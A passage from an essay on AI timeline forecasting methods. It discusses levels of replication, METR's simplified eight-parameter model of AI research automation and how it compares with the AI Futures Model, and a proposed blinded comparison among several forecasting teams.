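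AI forecasters have at least as much freedom. The AI 2027 model came close to a small many-analyst study, because FutureSearch and Lifland used the same benchmarks-and-gaps method and FutureSearch's date was about four years later than Lifland's. If many teams applied the same method independently, the spread of their dates would be a direct estimate of how far a competent team's choices can move a median.

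### What each level of replication can find

People use "replication" for several different checks, which can expose different errors.

| Check | What it can expose | What the results still share |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the published code | Bugs, and differences between the code and its description | Inputs, equations and expectations |
| Refit the model with new data | Outdated or mistaken inputs | Equations, and inputs that come from judgment |
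| Rebuild the model with other assumptions | Dependence on one equation or curve | Data, and usually the beliefs behind the inputs |
| Use separate data and separate people | Flaws in one dataset, and one group's hunches | Whatever the whole field believes or doesn't know yet |

A successful rerun doesn't show whether the date is right, because the same code with the same inputs has to give the same answer. Rerunning is still worth doing, since titotal's review found a nine-month bug that way. Refitting is more informative. Crox's update of Davidson's model showed how much the model's date depended on old growth rates, but it couldn't test the model's equations.

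A rebuild can do that if the new modeler makes different choices. The last kind of check settled the electron's charge, but it is rare in AI forecasting because few people collect the data. METR's investigation of Anthropic came closest to it by supplying measurements that the August model had not used.

### METR's eight-parameter model

The most useful rebuild so far is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa of METR published in February 2026. Kwa had already summarized the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, and found it very complex. Kwa's model has eight parameters and took about 15 hours to build and write up.

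Kwa was most worried about the parameter that determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. In the AI Futures Model, changing this one number could move the date of an AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa therefore left time horizons out and modeled the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, $f$, directly. If $C$ is the amount of computing power, $S$ is the efficiency of the software and $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, then

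$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{CS}{E}\right)^{v}.$$

The number $v$ measures how quickly better AI turns into more automation. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so if AI does half of them, the same staff can put twice as much work into each of the rest. Software then improves at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta},$$

where $L$ is the number of human researchers, $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ are the returns to labor and computing power, and $\beta$ determines how much harder each further improvement is. The two equations form a loop in which better software automates more research, and more automation improves the software.

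Kwa made two deliberately cautious assumptions. AI never automates quite everything, and work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others. The first version of the note listed a third, that time horizons don't accelerate, which METR removed from the list a day later. The median date for 99% automation was 2032. (The note gives both "mid-2032" and "late 2032".)

Lifland's median for an AC at the time was mid-2032, and Kwa concluded that the larger model's results were "fairly robust to simplifications". The agreement supports the AI Futures Model less than it first appears to, because the two models have a lot in common. Kwa describes the smaller model's inputs as educated guesses taken from other timelines models and from asking around. Its assumed growth in computing power after 2030 roughly follows the AI Futures Model's, and Kwa asked Lifland about one of that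 model's equations. This is normal, careful work, but it means that a mistaken belief common to METR and the AI Futures Project would probably be in both models.

The simpler model is also closely related to the uplift method that the AI Futures Project added in August. If AI does a share $f$ of the tasks, researchers are $1/(1-f)$ times as productive, so uplift minus 1 equals $f/(1-f)$, the left side of the first equation above. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, this quantity grows exponentially, as in the simple uplift formula. Kwa starts with effective compute growing about 13-fold a year (5-fold from software and 2.6-fold from computing power). The middle of the range for $1/v$ then gives a doubling time of about nine months, and the whole range gives 5 to 14 months, compared with the five months Kokotajlo used.

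The two share a formula, so their inputs are easy to swap. The table holds growth constant and starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that uplift was 2 in August 2026.

| Uplift required | Doubling every 5 months (Kokotajlo) | Doubling every 9 months (middle of Kwa's range) |
|---|---|---|
| 20, Kokotajlo's figure for an AC | May 2028 | November 2029 |
| 100, which is 99% automation | May 2029 | September 2031 |

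The dates are more than three years apart, and both the pace and the threshold matter. The comparison is rough because Kokotajlo's uplift is for coding and Kwa's is for AI research as a whole. Still, the choice of 99% automation is partly arbitrary. At 95%, which corresponds to an uplift of 20, Kwa's model would have given an earlier date, so the match with Lifland's mid-2032 depended on which automation level Kwa chose to report.

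In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, only slow automation and steeply diminishing returns delayed the date much, and it took both to push it past 2036. Kwa thought any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. Variations on one family of models don't support so strong a conclusion. All of them assume that effective compute turns smoothly into automated research, and someone who doubts this would not have built any of them.

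Kwa wanted to test the model on earlier data but thought this was probably impossible because AI had automated little research before 2025. METR's November study of Anthropic now allows a crude test. In Kwa's model, automation speeds up research by a factor of $(1/(1-f))^{\alpha}$. With inputs from the middle of Kwa's ranges, that factor is only about 1.2 by October 2026. The AI Futures Project reads METR's result as a factor of 1.7, which Kwa's model reaches by then only if almost every relevant input is at the fast end of its range. The test does not account for differences between one company's progress and the field's, and METR's estimate may be wrong. If it is right, both models underestimated how much AI was already helping, and comparing them in February would not have revealed the error.

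Since August the AI Futures Project has also preferred uplift to time horizons, partly for the reason Kwa gives, which is that people disagree strongly about how far the time-horizon trend will accelerate (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*). The change may well be an improvement, but it makes the two models more alike, so their agreement will be weaker evidence in future.

### A sealed comparison

A better test of AI timeline forecasts would combine blinding with separate teams. Klein and Roodman think blinding prevents bias more directly than having several teams does, but they note that the two work well together.

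An organizer first fixes the milestone, the condition (such as no deliberate slowdown) and how close the dates must be to count as agreement. Three or four teams that have not discussed the question each build a model. Each team tests its model on made-up inputs for which the organizer knows the right answer, so it can find bugs without seeing the model's real forecast. Other people estimate the real inputs, each with a written definition and a range, and give them to the organizer. The organizer runs every model with every set of inputs and shows everyone all the results at once. Each team also lists what it has read and whom it has talked to. These lists can't remove shared influences, but they let readers judge them.

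Swapping the inputs is what makes this more than a poll. In the invented example below, each team also supplied its own inputs.

| | Team 1's inputs | Team 2's inputs | Team 3's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1's model | **2034** | 2030 | 2037 |
| Team 2's model | 2038 | **2034** | 2041 |
| Team 3's model | 2031 | 2027 | **2034** |

If the teams had only published their own forecasts, in bold, all three would have said 2034 and looked like strong confirmation. The rest of the table runs from 2027 to 2041. Team 2 has a slow model and optimistic inputs, while Team 3 has a fast model and pessimistic ones. The likeliest explanation is that each team adjusted its inputs until its own model gave a date it found believable. If all nine dates had been close to 2034, that explanation would fail. (The teams might also have meant different things by the same input, which is why the definitions have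 to be in writing.)

Parts of this would be easy. Adding a hidden offset takes an afternoon, and anyone can already put their own inputs into the AI Futures Model on its website. The full version would take months, which is a serious drawback when forecasters revise their dates every quarter. That would have been far too slow for the AI Futures Project's urgent update in November 2026, so the full version makes more sense as a yearly check on the models than as a way to produce each forecast.

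Blinding can also hide something obvious. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who was looking for a rare decay and concentrated on reducing background noise, because an earlier experiment had suggested that any signal must be tiny. The signal was about a hundred times larger than expected and was visible in the first day's data. A blinded forecaster could also miss that a model gives an infinite time horizon next spring. Trial runs on made-up inputs would catch some of these problems. The team may still fix other mistakes after seeing the results, as long as it reports the dates from before and after the fix.

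The strongest practical objection is that few people can do this work, and most of them know each other and have read the same forecasts. An organizer couldn't find four expert teams unaware of the 2027 date. But people don't all need the same expertise. An economist can estimate how much research output depends on labor without having a view on AI, and a programmer can build a model from a written specification. In 1932 the physicist Frank Dunnington blinded his own measurement of the electron by asking a machinist, who didn't need to know any physics, to make one angle in the apparatus slightly different from the design and keep the actual angle secret from him.

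Experts already know the published dates, but a hidden offset prevents them from steering their estimates toward those dates. It doesn't remove errors that come from the evidence itself. For example, any team that sealed an estimate of algorithmic progress in 2020 would probably have relied on the same study that misled Cotra.
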